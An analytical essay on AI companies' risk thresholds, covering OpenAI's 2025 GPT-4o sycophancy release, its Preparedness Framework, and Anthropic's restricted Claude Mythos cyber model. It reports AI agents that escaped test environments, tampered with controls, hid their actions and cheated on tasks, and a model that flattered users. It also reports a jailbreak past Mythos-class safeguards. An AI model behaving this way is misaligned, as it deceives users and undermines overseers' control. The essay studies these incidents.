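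OpenAI first said, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. In a second, more specific account three days later, it said that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to raise. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

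### What the tests covered

OpenAI put the update through four kinds of checks before releasing it to everyone.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests of usefulness | Maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Hands-on use by experts | How the model feels in conversation | Some testers found its behaviour slightly "off" |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
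| A trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences and patterns of use | Users seemed to like it |

None of these checks tested for sycophancy, although OpenAI had discussed the risk of it in GPT-4o "for a while" and discouraged it in its published rules for how models should behave. Researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance, but their work had not yet become part of the release process. OpenAI hadn't asked the expert testers to look for sycophancy, and some of them were more concerned about changes in tone and style.

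The user trial was also weak because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that training had rewarded. A model that has learned to win thumbs-up ratings will tend to do well in a trial that counts them, whether or not its answers are good for people.

OpenAI therefore had good numbers and a few uneasy experts. It relied on the numbers, released the update, and later called this "the wrong call". In 2019 its staff had worried about GPT-2 after trying it out, and little harm followed. This time the testers were right to worry, and the measurements were misleading. Delaying a personality change for a week does very little harm, so under the cost-loss rule even a modest chance that the testers were right would have justified waiting.

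### The list OpenAI had just revised

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets thresholds in three tracked categories: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. When a model reaches the "High" threshold in a category, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. At the "Critical" threshold, it must have them during development too. OpenAI also studies five "research categories", such as models that deliberately underperform in tests, but has set no thresholds for them.

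Persuasion was one of four tracked categories in the earlier version of the framework, but OpenAI removed it from the framework in the revision. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would instead handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse. Some critics objected to the removal, according to Fortune (2025). Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, complained instead that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (existing models that have had further training), though he was happy overall that OpenAI had updated it.

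To become a tracked category, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without advanced AI, and either immediate in its effects or impossible to remedy. Sycophancy could meet the severity criterion, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. If a flattering model led to grave injury for one in 100,000 of its 500 million users, that would be 5,000 people. The last criterion is harder to meet, because the harm from flattery mostly builds up slowly and a company can withdraw the model in a day, though it can't undo what somebody has already done with the model's encouragement. Karnofsky had conceded that if-then commitments are poorly suited to such gradual harms.

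Requiring that a risk be measurable could by itself crowd out risks that are hard to measure. A risk needs a good test to get on the list, but people who build tests have less reason to work on risks that aren't on it. OpenAI's research categories could help, since they are meant for risks it can't yet measure well, but they didn't include sycophancy.

But dropping persuasion probably made no difference to the April release. Persuasion tests usually measure whether a model can change people's minds, while a sycophantic model mostly agrees with what they already think. The framework also covers only updates with a plausible chance of reaching a threshold, and a more agreeable personality doesn't make a model better at building weapons or breaking into computers. Sycophancy had no release test under the old list either.

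### Radiologists and a gorilla

The best-known evidence that people looking for one danger can miss others comes from psychology. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013) asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancer. The last set of scans also contained a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule, and 20 of the 24 radiologists missed it. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes how eye tracking showed that more than half of those 20 had looked directly at it. This failure to notice something visible but unexpected while concentrating on another task is called inattentional blindness.

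Radiologists have no reason to look for gorillas, so the result might not apply to dangers within their expertise. *The invisible breast cancer* (Williams, Carrigan and colleagues, 2021) tested this by having 50 radiologists mark lung nodules in a series of scans, the last of which also showed a breast mass 9.1 centimetres across. Thirty-three missed the mass, and the more experienced radiologists did no better than the others. A separate group of 30 saw the same scan with a list of possible findings that included a breast mass, and only one of them missed it.

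This supports the idea that people overlook what they aren't searching for, but it also complicates the case against lists, because the remedy that worked was a longer list. The experiment didn't test an open-ended search, though another study that Hults and colleagues review came closer. The researchers told radiologists that the patients were donating either a liver or a kidney, and asked them to report anything concerning in the scans. On average the radiologists found 44 percent of the abnormalities, with no significant difference between the organ they had in mind and the other one. The open instruction may have kept them from neglecting the second organ, but they still missed more than half of the abnormalities. The sample was small, and Hults and colleagues think most of the 14 medical studies they found don't clearly separate inattentional blindness from other reasons for missing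 things.

A company, unlike a single radiologist, can also assign one team to the list and another to look for everything else. Hults and colleagues suggest something similar for hospitals, with a second review by people who have different expectations.

These experiments are hard to apply to the GPT-4o update, mainly because OpenAI's testers did notice something. Some of them said the model seemed off, but the company released it because its other tests looked fine.

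### Did the list cause the lapse?

Blaming the list requires evidence that OpenAI would have done more about sycophancy without it. The most direct evidence would be a proposal for a sycophancy test that managers rejected because the tracked categories came first, or records of staff being moved from sycophancy to those categories. Karnofsky describes something similar at Anthropic, where he thinks work on a few listed security measures took effort away from broader improvements. No comparable account of OpenAI seems to be public.

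Comparing companies might also help show whether listing a risk changes what a company catches. Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its framework in September, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its own. If listing does matter, Google should in time release fewer manipulative models than OpenAI, other things being equal. But the two companies' products and users differ in many ways, so even a clear gap would be hard to interpret.

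OpenAI came closest to admitting a weakness when it wrote, in its second account, that its review of general behaviour had been "less robust and formalized" than its review of tracked risks. The safety tests that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested for hallucination and deception, but used those tests more to track progress than to stop a launch. This shows that the listed risks got more careful treatment, as OpenAI intended when it set a high bar for severity. It doesn't show that other risks got less attention as a result, because OpenAI might have tested less of everything without the framework.

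Ignorance explains part of the lapse. OpenAI said people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a primary focus. Clark made a similar admission about GPT-2, that its most disruptive use was probably one OpenAI hadn't listed. But ignorance can't explain the whole lapse, because staff had already been discussing sycophancy in this model.

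OpenAI may also have rushed. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in less than a year, which left little time to build new tests between them. However, the company already had its testers' warning when it decided to launch, and it describes that decision as a choice between two kinds of evidence, without mentioning a deadline.

The evidence therefore best supports the explanation that OpenAI trusted its users' approval more than its testers' judgement. The list may still have mattered, though more narrowly than the charge of crowding out suggests. OpenAI had a rule requiring safeguards before release if a model crossed a listed threshold, but it had no such rule for a tester's unease about a model's personality, so somebody had to argue for a delay despite good results.

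OpenAI's main remedy was a promise to treat problems with deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence is indirect measurements or testers' impressions and the user trial looks good. It also added tests for sycophancy to its release process. The promise to listen to testers sets no fixed threshold, so it depends on people judging well under commercial pressure, which precommitments were supposed to avoid. But OpenAI couldn't have applied a threshold for sycophancy in April, because its release process had no test for it.

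### What OpenAI measured afterwards

Six months later, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated how many people show signs of distress or dependence when they use ChatGPT. The table below lists its percentages, and the last column applies them to the 500 million weekly users of April 2025.

| Possible sign in a given week | Share of users | Number among 500 million |
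|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 350,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 750,000 |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 750,000 |

These figures estimate how many vulnerable people a change in the model's personality can reach. They don't measure harm from the April update or show that ChatGPT caused anybody's distress. Many people were in distress before chatbots existed. The estimates are also fragile because, as with the GPT-2 detectors, false alarms can outnumber real cases when the cases are rare. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged just three in every 10,000 users, those errors would make up more than 40 percent of the psychosis and mania figure.

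OpenAI then added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard safety tests for future models. Those tests had long covered suicide and self-harm. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default model in August, OpenAI had reported meaningful improvements in sycophancy and unhealthy emotional reliance. But in the new tests, which used deliberately difficult conversations, the August version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted in 77 percent of the conversations about suicide and self-harm, 50 percent of those about emotional reliance and only 27 percent of those about other mental health problems. By October an updated version scored 91, 97 and 92 percent.

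So the August model did best on the subject that OpenAI had tested for longest, and the largest gains came after OpenAI added tests for the other two. The tests may differ in difficulty, and OpenAI trained the new version with these problems in mind, so high scores on its own tests are no surprise. Clinicians also found 39 to 52 percent fewer bad answers from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, depending on the subject, though they agreed with one another only 71 to 77 percent of the time. The results suggest that adding a risk to its standard tests helps a company reduce that risk, but they can't show that the risks already on the list had delayed work on the others.

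### The agents that misbehaved in 2026

A later series of incidents provides a second test of OpenAI's list. In August 2026 the company reported that AI agents had broken into its systems during internal tests. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI* (2026), some agents escaped restricted test environments, worked together, tampered with company systems and tried to hide their actions. Others cheated on tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. The incidents culminated in a breach of Hugging Face in July.

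Researchers then documented a separate incident in which OpenAI's agents took over a German-language wiki about coding and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reports that OpenAI had not disclosed the incident because it was similar to others the company had already shared.

By the categories of the 2025 framework, these incidents were partly on the list:

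| What the agents did | Closest category | Did the category have a threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| Broke into computer systems | Cybersecurity | Yes |
| Escaped restricted test environments | Cybersecurity, together with long-range autonomy | Only for cybersecurity |
| Hid their behaviour or tampered with controls | Undermining safeguards | No |
| Cheated on unrelated tasks | None that clearly fits | No |
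| Edited the wiki | None that clearly fits | No |

OpenAI had anticipated much of this, warning in its framework that a model with strong hacking skills and enough autonomy might get around its restrictions and thereby weaken the company's ability to track every other risk. It therefore requires safeguards against misbehaviour by a model at the High cybersecurity threshold before using that model widely inside the company. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that cybersecurity is the only tracked category that triggers such safeguards.

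The weakness was that the tracked categories concern what a model can do, often with a malicious person directing it, while the incidents involved things agents did without anyone asking. OpenAI had included a model's tendencies in the definitions of only two categories, undermining safeguards and deliberate underperformance, and both were research categories. A model could therefore be well below every Critical threshold and still cheat, hide things or edit somebody else's wiki. The list had a gap, but that isn't evidence of crowding out, since work on cybersecurity would if anything have helped OpenAI understand the break-ins.

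US laws have a similar gap. Tyler Johnston, who runs an AI watchdog called the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the transparency laws passed so far would not cover these events. OpenAI said it was writing a framework for reporting such incidents, but as with sycophancy, it was doing so after the harm had made the need clear.

### A duty to look for unlisted risks

Defenders of thresholds can reply that a company could commit both to its thresholds and to a regular search for risks they don't cover. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act, takes this approach. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over a model. It also asks signatories to look for other serious risks to public health,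 safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Emotional dependence on a chatbot could plausibly count as a risk to public health, so in principle the Code reaches well beyond the list that OpenAI had in 2025.

It is less clear that the duty changes what companies find. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, its public summary of how it meets the Code and California's law, describes "structured processes" for identifying risks, which draw on its own research, outside experts and government agencies. So far, the framework lists only the four risk categories that the Code already names. OpenAI may have considered others and rejected them for good reasons in documents it hasn't published.

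Sycophancy would still be hard to fit into the document. OpenAI's examples of harmful manipulation are influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns, which have little to do with a chatbot that encourages one lonely person at a time. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory", has set no risk levels for it, and thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand. The document also gives more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage as examples of severe harm, but only if a single incident causes them. That threshold is far lower than the one in the Preparedness Framework, but harm spread over many separate conversations could stay below it however large the total became.

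OpenAI had tried an open-ended search before. Its earlier framework, which still tracked persuasion, included a process for identifying "unknown unknowns". Staff were already discussing sycophancy before the release, but the process didn't lead the company to test for it or treat it as a reason to stop.

A duty to look for new risks would therefore also need to specify what happens when somebody finds one. For example, a company could be required to decide within a month whether to test for each risk its staff or users report, and to publish its reasons when it decides not to. Until a test exists, the people who raised the concern could have the power to delay a release for a week or two. A delay that short would do little harm for an update like the one to GPT-4o, and it would have given OpenAI's testers time to work out what felt wrong.

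## Claude Mythos Preview, 2026: a warning judged against GPT-2

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave it only to selected partners, because its testers had found that the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. None of the thresholds in Anthropic's policy required this restriction. A year earlier, OpenAI had released a model that made some of its testers uneasy. People were comparing Anthropic's announcement to GPT-2 within a day, and when Anthropic released a public model of the same class in June, critics saw the release as the same trick again.

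### The decision and the evidence

Anthropic's staff began using an early version widely on 24 February, after a 24-hour review to check that it wouldn't damage the company's systems. Nicholas Carlini, whom Anthropic pays to stress-test its models, tried it that month while at a wedding in Bali and was staggered, according to OODA Loop's *How Anthropic Learned Mythos Was Too Dangerous for the Wild*. Researchers also asked an early version to break out of a sealed test environment and message Sam Bowman, a safety researcher. Bowman was in a park when he received its email, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*.

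Anthropic named eleven partners, including Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and gave more than 40 other organisations access to the model, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. They could use it only for cybersecurity. The plan was for them to find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools.

Jack Clark, who had defended the GPT-2 delay in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic, said Mythos was not a "special model". Boak and O'Brien (2026) report in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO* that he expected other companies to have similar systems within months, and Chinese developers to publish downloadable ones a year to a year and a half later. So the restriction, like the one on GPT-2, could only delay the spread of such systems, but this time the warning included rough dates.

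It also came with much more evidence. Mythos Preview had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It had also found a flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, in a line of code that an automated testing tool had run five million times without catching it. The table compares Mythos Preview with Anthropic's previous best model, using figures from Anthropic's system card and The Decoder.

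| Test | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing 1,507 known flaws from a description (the CyberGym benchmark) | 67% | 83% |
| Working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser, in several hundred attempts | 2 | 181 |
| Fully patched programs taken over, in a test on about 1,000 open-source projects | 1 | 10 |

Anthropic also reported limits to the model's abilities. In the system card's version of the Firefox test, the company had removed some of the browser's defences, and almost every success relied on the same two flaws, which Mozilla had since fixed. Outside testers found that the model could attack a small, weakly defended company network on its own, but it failed in a simulation of industrial equipment and found no new way out of a properly configured, up-to-date sandbox. The UK's AI Security Institute called the model a "step up" over earlier ones.

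Newport, in *Is Claude Mythos “Terrifying” or Just Hype?*, pointed to the CyberGym scores and called a rise of 16 percentage points solid incremental progress. The other two rows look more like a leap, but they don't contradict him. Suppose an attack takes ten steps in a row, and each step succeeds as often as the models did on CyberGym. The whole attack then works with probability

0.67¹⁰ ≈ 2% for Opus 4.6

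0.83¹⁰ ≈ 16% for Mythos Preview

The example shows how steady progress at each step can produce a sudden change in the result, although real attacks aren't made of ten independent benchmark tasks. Whether Mythos looked like a jump therefore depended on which test people chose, and a completed exploit matters more to an attacker than progress on the individual steps.

### "Scare, hype, release"

Within days, David Sacks, a critic of Anthropic and former White House AI czar, said on a podcast that whenever Anthropic is scaring people, one has to ask whether it is "part of their Chicken Little routine". But he thought this warning was "more on the real side", because models that get better at coding should also get better at finding bugs.

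Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, was less generous. In *What should we take from Anthropic's (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, he wrote in April that the model was probably not as dangerous as Anthropic claimed, though he admitted that he hadn't been able to use it. He went further in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, after the public release in June, writing that the world had not ended, Anthropic's valuation had leapt, and the model was suddenly safe enough to sell. He noted that Clark and Anthropic's Dario and Daniela Amodei had been among those behind the GPT-2 announcement, and accused them of repeating the same "scare, hype, release" routine for seven years.

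Ordinary readers also compared Mythos with GPT-2. The day after the Mythos announcement, surprisetalk (2026) reposted a 2019 news story, *OpenAI says its new model GPT-2 is too dangerous to release*, on the forum Hacker News. On the day of the June release, AbuAssar (2026) posted another article about GPT-2. One commenter there thought caution had been fairer in 2019, when nobody knew what good text generation would do, and called the Mythos warning a marketing gimmick. Another asked what a company could publish that people would accept as a genuine warning.

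The critics were right about some details. Newport cites a security researcher's complaint that the Firefox attack needed some defences switched off and built on flaws Opus had found, and Anthropic's description of the test supports both points. His other main evidence is weaker. The security company Aisle tested eight cheaper models on a flaw that Anthropic had advertised, and all eight detected it. But a reader pointed out under Newport's essay that Aisle had given the models the faulty piece of code, often with a hint, as Aisle acknowledged in its report. Finding that piece in a huge program is much harder. The reader added that Newport had counted this experiment twice, because he also cites the head of Hugging Face, who was describing the same one.

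*Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026), an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, cites Aisle's work for a different purpose. It argues that Mythos is probably not unique and that one company shouldn't decide how to release such models. If Mythos is not unique, withholding it achieves less, but the danger is greater because more companies will soon have the same ability.

The remaining charge concerns motive. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that the heads of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that researchers without company ties are just as worried. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics, over half put the chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment from AI at 10 percent or more. This is good evidence that the leaders are sincere about AI risk in general, but because sincere people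 can also exaggerate, it is little help in judging whether Anthropic exaggerated this model's abilities.

Newport advises discounting AI companies' claims almost entirely until somebody independent has checked them. That is reasonable, but it doesn't justify assuming that a model is safe. Suppose someone gives a new model a 30 percent chance of being seriously dangerous. If its developer would always warn about a dangerous model, but would also warn about half of the harmless ones for publicity, a warning should raise that estimate to 46 percent. If the developer would warn about every model, the estimate should stay at 30 percent, which can still be enough under the cost-loss rule to justify a good deal of caution.

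### Are past AI warnings full of failed predictions?

The GPT-2 comparison often comes with a broader claim that AI alarms have a long record of failure. One commenter on the April repost wanted a compilation of such alarms, including an early image generator that was supposedly too scary and an unreleased system that supposedly made OpenAI's researchers panic. Most of these are reports of someone's alarm or excitement, not predictions of a specific harm by a specific date.

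The best-known public warnings don't contain such predictions either. In 2023 one open letter called for a six-month pause in training the largest models, and another statement compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Neither gave a date for a disaster. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that year that AI could become smarter than people in 5 to 20 years, so his forecast can't fail before 2043. Few warnings have clearly failed, partly because few made testable predictions, which is a weakness in the warnings.

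Critics may also be counting proposed rules as predictions. In 2023 The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, proposed strict requirements for models trained with as little as 10²³ operations, because it thought such models could pose an existential risk if seriously misaligned. Developers might have had to withdraw models they couldn't show to be trustworthy. Meta had already published a model above that limit. The Future Society had not predicted that Meta's model would cause a catastrophe, but anyone who saw the model in ordinary use could easily conclude that the alarm had been false. A threshold set too low can therefore make warnings less credible even if nobody made a forecast.

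Marcus's seven-year pattern also includes few cases, because after GPT-2 AI companies mostly stopped withholding models and released them with safeguards instead. GPT-2 and Mythos Preview are two prominent cases of Clark and the Amodeis calling a model too risky for general release, and two cases are too few to establish a false alarm ratio.

### Fable 5 and the 90-minute order

On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone and Claude Mythos 5 to vetted partners. They are the same model, but Fable 5's classifiers normally redirect requests about cybersecurity, biology and some other subjects to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8, as *Behold Mythos!* explains. Anthropic said at least 95 percent of sessions involved no redirected requests. A company executive said the release came when it did because Anthropic had become more confident in its safeguards, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases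 its first Mythos-class model to the public*, notes that it came just over a week after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares to the public.

Marcus's description of a model that suddenly stopped being dangerous is unfair. Anthropic had announced in April that it would test the necessary safeguards on a less risky model and then make models like Mythos widely available, and it still restricted the version without those safeguards. GPT-2 was a clearer test of a warning because OpenAI eventually dropped its precaution entirely.

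Amazon's researchers almost immediately found a jailbreak that got past the safeguards and let users get information useful for a cyberattack. Amazon told Anthropic, and on 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem to White House officials during a call about something else, according to Fortune (2026). The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down. A source at the company told Axios that officials cited a national security threat without giving details. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that the White House imposed export controls that evening and that users lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m. Officials also worried about unauthorised access from China, according to *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* (Nolan, 2026).

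By 1 July the government had lifted the controls after Anthropic added more safeguards. That day a security expert was still calling the company's warnings pure hype (Crilly, 2026, *Security expert*). Anthropic also had the opposite problem, which was that officials seemed to believe the warnings. It had said repeatedly that models of this class were too dangerous for the public, and officials reacted accordingly when somebody showed that Fable 5's safeguards could fail.

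### Did GPT-2 weaken the response?

Governments and companies did a lot in response to Mythos, which suggests that the memory of GPT-2 had not made them complacent. The White House chief of staff arranged to meet Anthropic's chief executive ten days after the announcement, even though President Trump had tried in February to stop federal agencies from using the company's products. British officials tested the model, and the European Commission was in talks with Anthropic about its models.

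Businesses spent money on security. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to patch flaws that Mythos had found (Hendrix and Faler, 2026, *Bugmageddon?*). Competitors also became more careful. Nature's *Too dangerous to release* reports that OpenAI restricted its cybersecurity model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, and then that model's successor, to authorised users. In the autumn, Google gave Gemini 4 Carbon to a group of cyber defenders about two weeks before everyone else (Willison, 2026). These delays and restrictions look like the habit that some people at OpenAI had hoped to start with GPT-2.

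Many software maintainers had already seen AI get better at finding security flaws. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading developer of the Linux operating system, said that AI-written security reports had been so bad that they were funny, until "something happened a month ago, and the world switched." Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer program curl, was spending hours a day on such reports. Both were describing AI in general, so their accounts confirm the trend behind Anthropic's warning but don't show that Mythos was exceptional. The programmer Simon Willison said that calling a model "too dangerous to release" was a great way to build buzz, but he expected that the caution was warranted this time.

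The people who dismissed the warning were mostly commentators who couldn't use the model, while many of those who acted on it had access or could see the bugs. This makes sense, because people who can't check a claim must rely more on the speaker's reputation. Even Sacks, who had raised the issue of reputation, was persuaded by the argument that coding ability leads to hacking ability. *Mythical monster* (2026), an article in The Economist, also begins with GPT-2, then suggests that Dario Amodei may be right this time.

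GPT-2 may still have had some effect that is hard to see. Nobody knows how much governments and companies would have done without the 2019 episode, and good polling on the question is lacking. In late November, Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues (2026) complained in *Cybersecurity Monday* that the public seemed not to care about the biggest change in the history of cybersecurity. But that is an impression, and people can ignore software security without having heard of GPT-2.

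### Repairs, outages and attacks

By 13 November, researchers and companies had publicly disclosed more than 100,000 software flaws in 2026, or about 315 a day, compared with fewer than 140 a day in 2025. Microsoft fixed a record 622 flaws in its July update. These numbers support the claim that AI can find flaws faster than people can repair them. But they don't show how many of the flaws were serious, and many people were using models other than Mythos to look for them.

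The most visible disruption seems to have come from the repairs. Between 12 and 17 November, Microsoft's email failed for more than 450 million users, the US aviation authority grounded every flight in the country, and the National Security Agency's classified network went down. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, counts seven such outages and reports that every affected organisation denied that a hack was the cause. Most blamed an upgrade or fix that went wrong. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the country was "not under systemic attack", according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘This, I’m sorry to say, is just the opening chapter’*.

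The link to AI is plausible but incomplete. McAfee (2026), in *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington*, describes a news report that bank executives and the NSA told members of Congress the outages came from attempts to fix weaknesses AI had identified. The report relied on three anonymous sources. But Nanos and colleagues attribute the grounded flights to a router upgrade, which may have had nothing to do with AI. Old equipment makes any hurried change riskier, and Geller (2026), in *‘What the hell is going on?’*, expects businesses to struggle to upgrade systems that weren't designed for this many threats.

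If the link is real, the outages count as part of the cost of protection in the cost-loss rule. Protection then costs more than the price of some contractors, and the case for rushing every patch is weaker than it looked in April. But waiting is also dangerous. Nicole Perlroth, a former New York Times cybersecurity reporter, wrote that the average time attackers take to exploit a flaw had fallen to minus seven days, meaning they typically strike a week before a fix is available.

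Attacks also continued. CBS News reported that cyberattacks had hit several US agencies in recent weeks, including one that breached the Air Force's main cloud platform, according to Slashdot's *More Cyberattacks. But Will They Force Us To Better Secure Our Systems?* (2026). It isn't possible to tell from a breach alone whether AI helped. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, which was evidence that AI systems could carry out real intrusions, but not that criminals were using a model like Mythos to do so.

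Anthropic was right to warn that models of this kind could find serious flaws in large numbers. It is still unclear whether general access to Mythos Preview would have led to much more harm from attackers, as Anthropic also warned. The restricted release may have prevented that harm by giving defenders a head start, but we would also see little harm if the danger had been exaggerated. Nature reports that some people may have got into Mythos without permission, so the restriction may have been imperfect.

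A useful test would compare attacks on software that partners had scanned with attacks on similar software they hadn't. Clark's dates provide a second test. If downloadable models with the same skill appear by about the end of 2027 and attacks on unpatched systems don't increase, the fear of general release will look exaggerated. If attacks rise sharply, the warning was early and the delay probably did some good.

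### A risk without a threshold

In a footnote to the system card, Anthropic states that its decision not to make Mythos Preview generally available "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements." Under that policy, Anthropic had assessed the model for known and novel chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by the AI, and automated research, and concluded that catastrophic risk remained low in all these areas. The system card has a separate chapter on cybersecurity tests, but the policy set no threshold for cybersecurity.

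Anthropic's policy had never included a threshold for cyber operations. Williams and Freund point out that the old version mentioned them only as an ability under "active assessment", and that the February rewrite removed even that mention without explanation. They suggest that Anthropic may have thought cyberattacks were unlikely to be catastrophic. The rewrite came out on 24 February, the day Anthropic's staff got an early version of Mythos Preview. The timing is probably a coincidence, since the rewrite had taken about a year, but it shows how badly a list of thresholds can fail to anticipate the next problem.

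Anthropic's most consequential safety decision that spring did not result from any of its own thresholds, which weakens the case for having them. But its staff tested the model for the listed risks and still noticed an unlisted one, which is hard to reconcile with the criticism that lists make people overlook other risks. The unlisted risk was cybersecurity, for which OpenAI's framework had a threshold and Anthropic's did not.

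Writing a good threshold would have been difficult. According to Anthropic, Opus 4.6 had already found more than 500 exploitable flaws that nobody knew about, and the company had released it to the public. A rule against releasing any model that could find new flaws would have blocked that release, apparently with little reason. Anthropic would have learned almost nothing from a threshold based on Cybench, an older set of hacking challenges, because Mythos Preview solved every challenge the company ran. The number of working exploits might have been a better measure, but someone would have had to guess in advance what number between 2 and 181 made a model dangerous.

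Relying on judgement also caused problems. Anthropic had said that safeguards must come before general release, but not how well they had to work. When Amazon found its jailbreak, there was no agreed standard for deciding whether Fable 5 had failed. Anthropic thought the model could stay available, but the government disagreed and set a 90-minute deadline. A published requirement, such as the number of hours that skilled testers must spend without finding a general jailbreak, would have given both sides a standard to check the model against. It would also have made Anthropic harder to accuse of timing the release to suit its share sale.

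Judgement can also narrow people's attention. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, argue that policymakers treated Mythos as a hacking tool when they should have asked whether people could keep such a model under control. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that efforts to keep models away from attackers may draw money away from repairing weak systems. These are arguments about what might happen, not measurements of where attention or money went, but either problem could arise without a formal list.

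Holding back Mythos Preview was also a fairly easy test of Anthropic's judgement. The company gave partners up to $100 million in free use, but it planned to charge them afterwards, and the announcement brought it enormous publicity. Two months later it was selling a model of the same class. We therefore can't tell from this case whether Anthropic, without a binding rule, would hold back a model if doing so meant losing its place among the leading developers, though this doesn't make the decision wrong or insincere.
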